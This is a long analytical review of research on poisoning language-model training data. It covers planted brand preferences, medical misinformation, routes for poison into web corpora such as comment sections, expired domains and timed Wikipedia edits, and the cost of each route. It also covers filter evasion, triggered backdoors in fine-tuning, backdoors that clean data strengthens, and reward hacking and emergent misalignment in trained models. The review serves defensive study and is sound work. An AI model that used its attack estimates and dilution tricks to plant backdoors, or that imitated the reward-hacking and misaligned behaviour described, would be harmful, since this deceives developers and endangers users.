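Interpolating between the doses on a logarithmic scale, moving a model by 11 points takes between 220,000 and 490,000 tokens at all five sizes, with no steady trend, while the corpus grows twentyfold. If the effect depended only on the tokens' share of the corpus, the requirement would have grown twentyfold too. Slower growth remains possible, since the requirement is lowest at 150 million parameters and highest at 1.3 billion. Those two points alone would give b ≈ 0.4 in m ∝ N^b.

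By the water-filter argument, a claim about cars or aircraft should face more competition as the corpus grows, so these numbers are better for the attacker than expected. Perhaps few of the extra pages address which company is better. Or the larger models may have offset the added competition, since model and corpus grew together here, as in most of the gibberish runs.

The 260,000 tokens came from only 40 texts. Each text is about 38 words long, or perhaps 50 tokens, so the total is some 5,000 copies, with each text appearing about 130 times. The model had to apply the preference to questions it hadn't seen, but these results don't show whether 5,000 differently worded comments would have more or less effect than 5,000 copies.

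### A preference in likelihoods is not yet a recommendation

Graf and colleagues measured which of two prepared answers a model assigns a higher probability. Users, however, see the text a model writes and may act on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how well the probability measurement predicts what the model writes.

The researchers took eight existing models and trained them further on false statements about capital cities, using 1,000 statements for each false fact. In a direct test, which compared likelihoods much as the brand test did, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then tested whether the models would use the same knowledge to make a decision in a game. Eight cards each show a city, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contains the capital, and a fixed rule picks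 a card from the answers. The models picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained in the same way on true statements. One 9-billion-parameter model preferred the false capital 99.6% of the time in the direct test but picked its card 2.7% of the time in the game.

The damage went beyond the planted answer. The rule sometimes gave a third city, because some of the model's answers fitted the true capital and others the false one. Overall accuracy fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Comparing likelihoods can also miss an effect, because some models wrote the false claim even though they rated the true answer as more likely.

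In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 short passages based on Facebook posts that wrongly reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires, using twelve prompts, ten of which didn't mention arson. The model said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

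The hundred passages made up 1.76% of a short extra training run of 256,000 tokens, a far higher poison rate than in any of the pretraining experiments. The run also came at the very end of training, so the result is weak evidence of what 100 passages would do in a corpus of billions of tokens. It does affect how to read the brand results, because an 11-point shift in likelihood could mean a much smaller change in what a model recommends, and a shift close to zero doesn't prove that the model is unaffected.

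### Why fine-tuning may wear down preferences but not commands

After pretraining, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety examples. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Size also mattered when models had the same number of poisoned tokens. With about 2.7 million, the 65-million-parameter model kept a shift of 7.4 points and the 709-million-parameter model kept 2.7. But in agents trained by Hu and colleagues, attack success after post-training rose with size, from 13.1% in the smallest to 92.7% in the largest, with 100 million poisoned tokens in each.

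These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues know how strong the preference was before fine-tuning, so they can say how much of it survived. The commands have no such baseline, because the pretrained models couldn't yet handle the chat format. The larger agents may have forgotten as much as the smaller ones but learned the command more thoroughly in the first place. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training, but they didn't test this separately.

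The content of the clean data probably matters more. If a trigger never appears in fine-tuning, the model has no occasion to unlearn its response to it. Ordinary chat data does include questions about which of two products is better, or similar ones, and a well-behaved assistant tends to give a balanced answer. If larger models learn that habit better, they would also lose more of a planted preference. This is a guess, but the older experiments partly fit it. Zhang and colleagues gave triggered attacks and untriggered preferences the same post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The triggered attack that makes a model copy out its prompt got stronger with model size, but neither the preferences nor the attack that produces gibberish showed a clear trend.

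The form of the poison may explain why so little of the preferences survived. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, which resemble the demonstrations that did badly in the agent experiments. But the form doesn't explain the direction of the trend with model size, because with the file path even the demonstrations worked best in the largest model.

Training length relative to model size also differed. All three agents trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The brand models all trained on 40 tokens per parameter. A small model that trains for so long on clean text might have less capacity left for a rare association, which would exaggerate the advantage of size.

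The two sets of models also barely overlap in size, since one runs from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the other from 600 million to 4 billion. Most of the decline in the brand experiments happens below 709 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the preference that survived rose slightly at all three poison rates, though it fell slightly when the team used other formats for the poisoned text. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since in the 709-million-parameter model the highest dose left a smaller shift after fine-tuning (0.9 points) than the lowest (1.5).

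I think a triggered behaviour is more likely to last than a preference, and the effect of model size on either is unsettled. Planting a command and a preference in the same models, across several sizes and seeds, would test this much better than comparing these two papers.

### Two thousand articles of medical misinformation

False medical claims also work without a trigger, and their harm is easier to see. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The poison consisted of 2,000 articles that a language model wrote for five dollars. This led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to the passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

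That article's headline overstates a 4.8% increase by saying that the "whole thing" becomes compromised. The quoted sentence doesn't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes the prompts as adversarial. If they were, the figure doesn't measure the extra risk to someone asking an ordinary question. TechSpot reports that at the same poison rate, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That is a total, not an increase, so it can't be compared with the 4.8% without a clean model's error rate.

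Still, the effect was hard to detect and remove. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt did much to reduce the harm. In other runs, the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on chosen medical topics. Those models also produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the poison hadn't touched, which an evaluation limited to the attacker's topics would miss.

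Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Both the corpus and the number of articles are 20 times larger, so they assumed that the poison rate has to stay the same. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned articles rather than their share of the corpus, the original 2,000 might be enough. The brand results suggest this, but they come from corpora of at most 52 billion tokens, and the web already has a great deal of accurate text about vaccines.

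## How many web pages must be altered for a poisoned document to reach the corpus

An outsider who wants 250 poisoned documents in a corpus first has to get them past the crawler and the developer's filters.

### From web page to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for most of the process. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. The archives store pages as HTML, so a program first extracted the readable text. Simple rules then removed spam sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repeated text. A classifier removed everything that wasn't in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

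Deduplication cut the number of documents to 9.7 billion, partly because crawlers keep returning to the same pages. The developers then sorted the documents by topic, scored their quality and drew a training mix that included 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the number they started with.

Deduplication gives less protection than those figures suggest. When the developers found several near-identical copies of a page, they kept the most recently crawled one, so a page with a new comment would replace its older, clean version. They also removed passages repeated across pages, but mainly those of at least 500 bytes, about twice the length of a 40-word comment.

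Attackers also have to wait for their text to reach a model. The archives end in December 2024, a year before the report came out, so nothing posted in 2025 could have reached the model through them.

### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to calculate their figure of 0.13% for a comment on a randomly chosen page. The method multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the text having passed the previous step.

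The first is the chance that a page has a comment section at all. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages, replaced real comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the same text extractor that the Olmo team used. It kept 71.9% of the comments. The third is the chance of passing the filters. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% passed the language filter and 47.1% passed the quality filter, which comes to 5.5% overall. So the inclusion probability is

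p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus must therefore try about n/p pages, or roughly 190,000 for 250 documents. That many attempts would yield 250 on average, so the attacker would fall short about half the time. If the pages are independent, trying 15% more would make at least 250 almost certain.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail at once because the page takes no comments. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will use, but even that attacker can see whether a page has a comment section and what language it is in. Their stage rates give very different totals for attackers who choose their pages:

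| Pages the attacker tries | Chance of inclusion | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Pages with comments | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| English pages with comments | about 10% | 2,600 |
| Pages with comments that would pass every filter | 72% | 350 |

The last row is a best case for the attacker because it assumes that whether the text passes the filters depends on the page and not on the added comment. Two results give this assumption some support. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with poisoned ones, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. Survival also did not improve significantly when they had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

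### Weak points in the estimate

The 3.4% figure includes all pages with comments, even those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count of comment software, only about 23% of the pages allowed posting without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the number of random pages they must try rises above 800,000.

That separate count is also hard to reconcile with the 3.4%. It lists about 373,000 pages with comment software in 100 archive files. The November 2025 crawl had about 23,000 pages per file, so this would be about 16% of pages. The count may include pages that have comment software but don't display comments. The first factor could be several times too high or too low, though this matters much less for an attacker who tries only pages with an open form.

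For ethical reasons, the researchers posted nothing on real websites. They edited saved pages and tested automated posting on their own copies of WordPress, which runs most of the comment sections they found. Real sites have spam filters and moderators, and a crawler must return before the comment is removed. HalfLife accounts for neither, so the true probability for an attacker who posts blindly is likely lower. The corpus filters also come from a single open pipeline, and large commercial developers may crawl and filter quite differently.

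The 190,000 figure also combines two mismatched numbers, because the 250 comes from long documents full of gibberish and the 0.13% comes from short, fluent comments. Graf and colleagues' brand-preference experiment is a fairer example because it used the same kind of text. Shifting a model's preference by about 11 points before fine-tuning took around 5,000 short copies in the corpus. At the rates above, that would mean almost 4 million random pages, or about 130,000 comments on pages that have a comment section. A network of automated accounts could still do this, but one person could no longer do it in a weekend.

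### Advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it and doesn't run the page's scripts, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Buying advertisements would otherwise be a convenient way to put text on other people's pages, since an ad network places it without asking each site owner.

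Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. About three quarters of the ad slots displayed an advertisement inside a separate frame, which keeps its contents out of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, not text from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that the site owner approves, which might reach the corpus.

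### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps false claims

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on 257 to 310 poisoned pages for each of four attacks, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages, and text that repeats the user's question word for word survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. For harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and a backdoor is of little use to the attacker without its trigger.

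If a developer rewrote everything and discarded the originals, an attacker would have to alter about 290,000 random pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 documents with a false claim into the corpus. For gibberish, the attacker would have to alter about 16 million. Rewriting gives no protection if the developer also trains on the originals.

The rare triggers researchers tend to use therefore look fragile. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose about everyday file paths, which a rewriting model is probably less likely to change, though nobody seems to have tested this.

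### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Attackers have had more reliable ways to get poisoned data into a corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the listed address.

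For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of images. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. In a test, a model was trained on a local copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images (0.00025%) replaced, all hosted on domains that could have been bought for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. When the goal was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene, it worked more than 90% of the time.

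Here the inclusion probability is close to 1, because the list already names the page. The attacker misses only the people who downloaded the images earlier. To count later downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs that someone had already used this attack, and found none.

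Their second attack was on Wikipedia. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia makes these twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

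"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot if each were made just before its article was copied. In the other languages studied, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. At 6.5%, placing 250 poisoned articles takes about 3,800 edits, though Wikipedia would probably block an account long before that. The edits also have to be in a snapshot that a developer will use, such as the March 2023 one used by the Olmo team.

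### What dataset makers changed

The remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If the list includes a hash for each image, a downloader can reject replacements. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the collections added hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the revised version of LAION's largest collection also lists a hash with each address. But three collections released after Carlini and colleagues' paper first appeared had no hashes.

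Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Site owners had resized or re-encoded many of the rest.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed snapshotting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report a change to the snapshots.

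The US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and international partners. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the guidance cites the $60 figure and recommends hash checks, regular re-scraping by curators and formal certification of data.

These defenses do little against poisoned comments. A hash can prove that a page hasn't changed since the crawl, but the comment was already on the page when it was crawled.

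### Poison Fountain and Pravda

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an open attempt to damage language models in general. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Participating website owners send AI crawlers to a feed that produces new text and code on every request, much of it subtly wrong.

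For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, three researchers checked 322 items from the feed by hand and found false facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them. When they ran the feed's code through a public code-filtering pipeline, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Someone would still have to upload the feed's code to public repositories, where that pipeline gets its data.

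Very little of Poison Fountain's output has turned up in web archives. Common Crawl captured 14 pages from the feed between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own address. If the other monthly crawls were about the size of May's, those 14 were among 13 billion pages. The true number could be higher, because the text is different every time, so nobody can search for it on sites that haven't announced they take part. But general damage probably depends on the poison rate, and 0.1% of a billion-document corpus is a million poisoned documents of typical length. The researchers trained no models on the output, and there is no evidence so far that Poison Fountain has harmed one.

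Pravda, a network of pro-Russian news sites, has got much further. It publishes on its own sites, so it doesn't need anyone else's comment section. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 pieces of the network's English-language content by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. If only 5% of those pages passed a developer's filters, 2,000 would reach the corpus.

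DFRLab's claim that this will "almost certainly skew" what models say on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy is a prediction rather than a measurement. A filter that blocks known propaganda sites could remove most of the pages at once.

### What a filter has to remove

Suppose a developer tries to filter out the gibberish attack, and that 100 poisoned documents are harmless while 250 are not. If m poisoned documents have got as far as the filter, it must remove at least this share of them:

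r = 1 − 100/m

If the attacker posts 250 documents, the filter has to catch 60% of them to let only 100 through. It has to catch 96% of 2,500 documents and 99.6% of 25,000. Each time the attacker posts ten times as many, the share the filter can miss falls to a tenth. If the true threshold were 200 documents instead of 100, the filter would have to catch 20% of 250 and 92% of 2,500.

Poisoned documents are so rare that a filter's false alarms can far outnumber its correct detections. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about a million clean ones. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, so people couldn't feasibly find them by reading everything the filter flagged.

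The developer can discard the flagged documents without reading them. A million documents is only 0.1% of the corpus, and the Olmo team left out about two thirds of the web documents that remained after deduplication. Removing another 0.1% would do little harm unless the documents flagged by mistake are hard to replace. That can happen with existing filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that rule-based filters, at their usual settings, removed substantial amounts of high-quality technical text.

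Catching 96% of the poisoned data is the harder part. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also ran the poisoned data from three published attacks, and clean versions of the same texts, through public filtering pipelines. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often.

Purpose-built detectors have a mixed record, and most of the tests come from other settings. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on fine-tuning data, and most configurations caught no poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) suppressed a range of attacks on collections of images and captions, but it also removed good data from collections that contained no poison. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a survey and test of filters for retrieved documents, found that 12 of 21 published evaluations didn't give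 the false alarm rate at the setting actually used, so the arithmetic above can't be done for them.

### Whether larger corpora make the attack on the web harder

If an attacker needs m poisoned documents in the corpus and a fraction p of altered pages reach it, the attacker must alter m/p pages. That number can grow even if m stays constant. If p halved every time the corpus doubled, the attacker would have to alter twice as many pages each time, so a larger corpus would make the model harder to poison.

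Stricter filtering lowers p. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran Poison Fountain's text through C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, three public recipes for turning Common Crawl into training text. The last column below is calculated from the survival rates in that test.

| Recipe | Raw crawl kept | Poison Fountain text kept | Crawled pages needed for 250 in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | 50.8% | about 490 |
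| FineWeb | 8.7% | 13.0% | about 1,900 |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 250,000 |

The bottom figure is very rough, because 0.1% of the sample is a single document, but the choice of filtering recipe changes the number of pages an attacker must alter by a factor of several hundred. The filters respond to format rather than truth. In another test, changing a single formatting detail raised the share of machine-generated nonsense that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. An attacker who knows the recipe could therefore format pages to pass a strict filter, offsetting much of its effect.

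Stricter filters also leave less text to train on. DCLM-baseline kept only 1.2% of a sample that FineWeb had already accepted. A developer who wants a larger corpus from the same crawls has to loosen the filters, which raises p and makes the attack easier.

The other way to get a larger corpus is to use more crawls. The monthly crawls themselves aren't growing, with 2.29 billion pages in Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and 2.16 billion in Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Common Crawl gives the same 2.16 billion for October 2026. About 70% of the addresses in the May crawl had appeared in earlier ones, so a comment that stays online gets more than one chance. If each crawl has a probability c of visiting the page, the chance that at least one of k crawls picks up the comment is

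1 − (1 − c)^k

If each monthly crawl has a 10% chance of catching a poisoned comment, a year of crawls has a 72% chance of catching it at least once. The Olmo team repeated web pages that scored well for quality in its training data, so a model might see a comment on such a page several times.

Growth alone therefore gives little reason to expect p to fall, and p may well rise. Graf and colleagues measured one crawl and one pipeline, so their estimate can't show a trend. Developers could lower p deliberately, whatever the size of the corpus. The researchers suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing crawls to find new text. Removing all comments would close this route almost completely, but models would lose much ordinary human discussion, and it wouldn't stop a publisher like Pravda.

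## Poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets

Each example in a fine-tuning set pairs a request with the answer the model should learn to give. Alpaca, a popular public set, has 52,000 examples, and many sets have only a few thousand. An attacker hired as a contractor to write 1% of a 10,000-example set would control 100 examples and would not have to wait for a web crawler to collect them. But the set is also small enough for a developer to have people read all of it.

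Users can also poison a model if its developer trains it on their conversations with it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated such a system in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* and found that the model became markedly less honest when 10% of its users were biased.

In 2023, Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed that about 100 poisoned examples could make T5, an older language model, treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. Souly and colleagues point out that neither this study nor other early studies of fine-tuning attacks tested how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

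### Fifty poisoned examples among a thousand or a hundred thousand

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Each poisoned example paired such a request with a harmful answer. For every poisoned example, they added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the set was ordinary, harmless instruction data. They shuffled each set, trained the model on it once and ran each setting five times.

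The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and a hundredfold increase in set size barely changed it. The equation they fitted to the results is

ASR = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^β)

where N is the size of the set and β the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and N raised to a power close to zero is close to 1 whatever N is. The table shows success rates calculated from the equation.

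| Poisoned examples | Set of 1,000 | Set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

Adding clean data weakens the attack only when the attacker has too few poisoned examples for it to be reliable anyway. The equation's figures are only a guide, because it can't predict a compliance rate above 86%. One real model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests.

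The team repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, and the team couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to make the English-to-German switch from their pretraining experiments. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. Most settings had only one to three runs, so the experiments could have missed a modest increase in the number of poisoned examples needed for larger sets.

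The equation for this experiment, (2/N)^(0.9^β), gives 80% success at 32 poisoned examples in the smallest set and 37 in the largest, well below the numbers needed in the runs. Rounding may explain the gap, since a base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give 54 and 63. A hundredfold larger set could therefore require nine more poisoned examples instead of five, which is still very few.

The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A count of "50 to 90" therefore applies only to one way of training.

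The backdoor would be hard to notice in ordinary use. A Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused every harmful test request that lacked the trigger. It lost some general ability, falling from 95% to 75% on an easy science test, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%.

### Early, late or shuffled

In the Llama experiments, the poison was most effective when it was shuffled in with the harmless examples, and developers commonly shuffle their training data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end, 100 examples were enough to implant the backdoor but 20 were not. The attack needed more poison when ten times as many harmless examples came first, which suggests that those examples made the backdoor harder to learn. The researchers have no good explanation for this. When the learning rate declined steadily during training,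 poison at the end had almost no effect because the last updates were so small.

The results are less clear when the poisoned examples come at the start of fine-tuning. According to one passage in the paper, 20 examples were enough, but according to a figure caption, early poisoning was mostly ineffective. In a longer test, the backdoor almost disappeared after the model was trained on 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples it had been trained on.

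Counterexamples weaken the backdoor much faster than ordinary clean data. In GPT-3.5-turbo models trained with 90 or 180 poisoned examples in 10,000, fine-tuning on 50 to 100 German questions answered in English cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. A developer would have to know what the backdoor does to write such examples.

### Poison that works only after dilution

In those experiments clean data did little. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it made the attack work.

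The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a habit from text that another copy of the same model wrote, even though the habit isn't visible in the text. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. The clean examples were lists that the ordinary model wrote for users with other names or no name.

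A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of ordinary questions that included the name, and for none that didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced more than 4% German answers.

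With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect rose from zero with no poison to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to zero when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the effect at 30% poison was only 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain.

The attacker still needs a minimum number of examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect. With 500, 18% of answers were in German at the end of training, and with 1,500, 70% were. That is several times as many examples as the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo took, and repetition widens the gap, because Clarke's team showed the model each list ten times and Souly's team showed each example once. The gap is not surprising, since the GPT-3.5-turbo examples contained German answers and the poisoned lists contained none.

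Enough clean data can also weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect nearly vanished once there were 200,000 clean ones and most batches contained no poison. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted with 400,000 clean ones.

### From bird names to misaligned answers

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 600 examples in which a user with the trigger name asks for a bird and gets a name that went out of use after the 19th century. Training on these examples alone rarely changed the model's other behavior. After the team added 20,000 examples in which other users get current bird names, Qwen3-8B answered 71.9% of the trigger user's general questions as if it were living in the 19th century, up from 8.1%. The real figure is probably lower, because the team used another model to judge the answers. When a person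 checked 220 of the answers this judge had counted from a second model, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

A third experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring rule instead of doing the task well. The poisoned examples showed harmless reward hacking under an instruction that only the score mattered. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, so that a model won't also reward hack in normal use. The clean examples were honest answers under an ordinary instruction.

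All the sets had 970 examples. When every example was poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned (for example, telling a worried relative that a swallowed button battery is safe). The untrained model's rate was 4.3%. When only a fifth of the examples (194) were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

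A small image classifier behaved similarly. When its training data included 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch, it made the intended mistake on 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%.

### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple regression model. Every poisoned list has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). If all the lists are poisoned, the two features always occur together, so the data can't show which one is linked to German. Clean lists have the task but neither the name nor the hidden habit, so they show that the task isn't the cause.

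Let T be the part of the habit that the model links to the task and G the part that it links to the trigger. With P poisoned and K clean examples, training amounts to minimizing

P(1 − T − G)² + (a + qK)T² + cG²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which is zero when T and G add up to 1. The clean examples appear in the second term, because any habit linked to the task produces errors on them. How much they count depends on q, which is 1 if their task is the same as in the poison and 0 if it is unrelated. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model. The researchers assume that c is much larger than a, since a name is a faint feature of a long prompt and the model has to change more to attach a habit to it. The minimum is at

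G = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qK))

An ordinary question from the trigger user contains the name but no number task, so only G affects the answer. The next table shows the result for 5,000 poisoned examples, using the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Linked to the task (T) | Linked to the trigger (G) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 of the same kind | 0.19 | 0.63 |
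| 100,000 of the same kind | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 unrelated | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, the model learns the habit but associates it with number lists, so the habit doesn't appear in conversation. Adding clean number lists makes the model associate the habit with the name instead. The formula also implies that reaching a given G takes a minimum number of poisoned examples, P. However much clean data there is, G can't exceed 1/(1 + c/P), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples but only 0.21 for 400.

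The formula fits the general shape of the results better than the details. If the clean lists count fully (q = 1), the peak should come when half the data is poisoned, but it came at 30–35%. A lower q would move the peak, but it is hard to justify because the clean lists, which are number lists for other users, are about as similar to the poison as clean data can be. The formula also implies that poison alone never works, yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Because the formula doesn't include batches, it can't explain why 500 poisoned lists lose their effect among 200,000 clean ones.

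It does suggest why extra clean data made so little difference in the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. Both sets already contained contrasting examples, either refusals of requests without the trigger or English answers to ordinary questions. Once a set has enough of these, adding more has little effect, as the small increase from 0.63 to 0.76 shows. Souly's team always matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned examples, so their Llama results don't show what happens when a developer's safety data contains far more refusals than there are poisoned examples.

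### Which clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean part of the reward-hacking set with other common datasets, keeping 20% of the examples poisoned.

| Clean examples | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Honest answers to the same kind of task | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
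| Math word problems | 6.0% |
| None, all examples poisoned | 6.7% |

The effect of the number lists depended more on the choice of clean data. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% if the original model had written the answers to the instructions, and to 10.4% if those answers came with the dataset. For the bird names, the most effective clean data gave modern names for the same birds, while general instructions had no effect.

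A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it could therefore find nothing, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch into a larger set. All the language models in these experiments were small, and the team nearly always fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. They haven't tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

### Broad changes of character

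Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An attacker could try to cause it with examples that look like ordinary mistakes.

The share of bad examples needed varies widely between studies. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of them were subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75%. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and set size. Their charts show clear moral effects only when more than 75% of the financial, health or legal data was wrong, and none for code. They warn in their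 conclusion of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%, but their charts don't support this.

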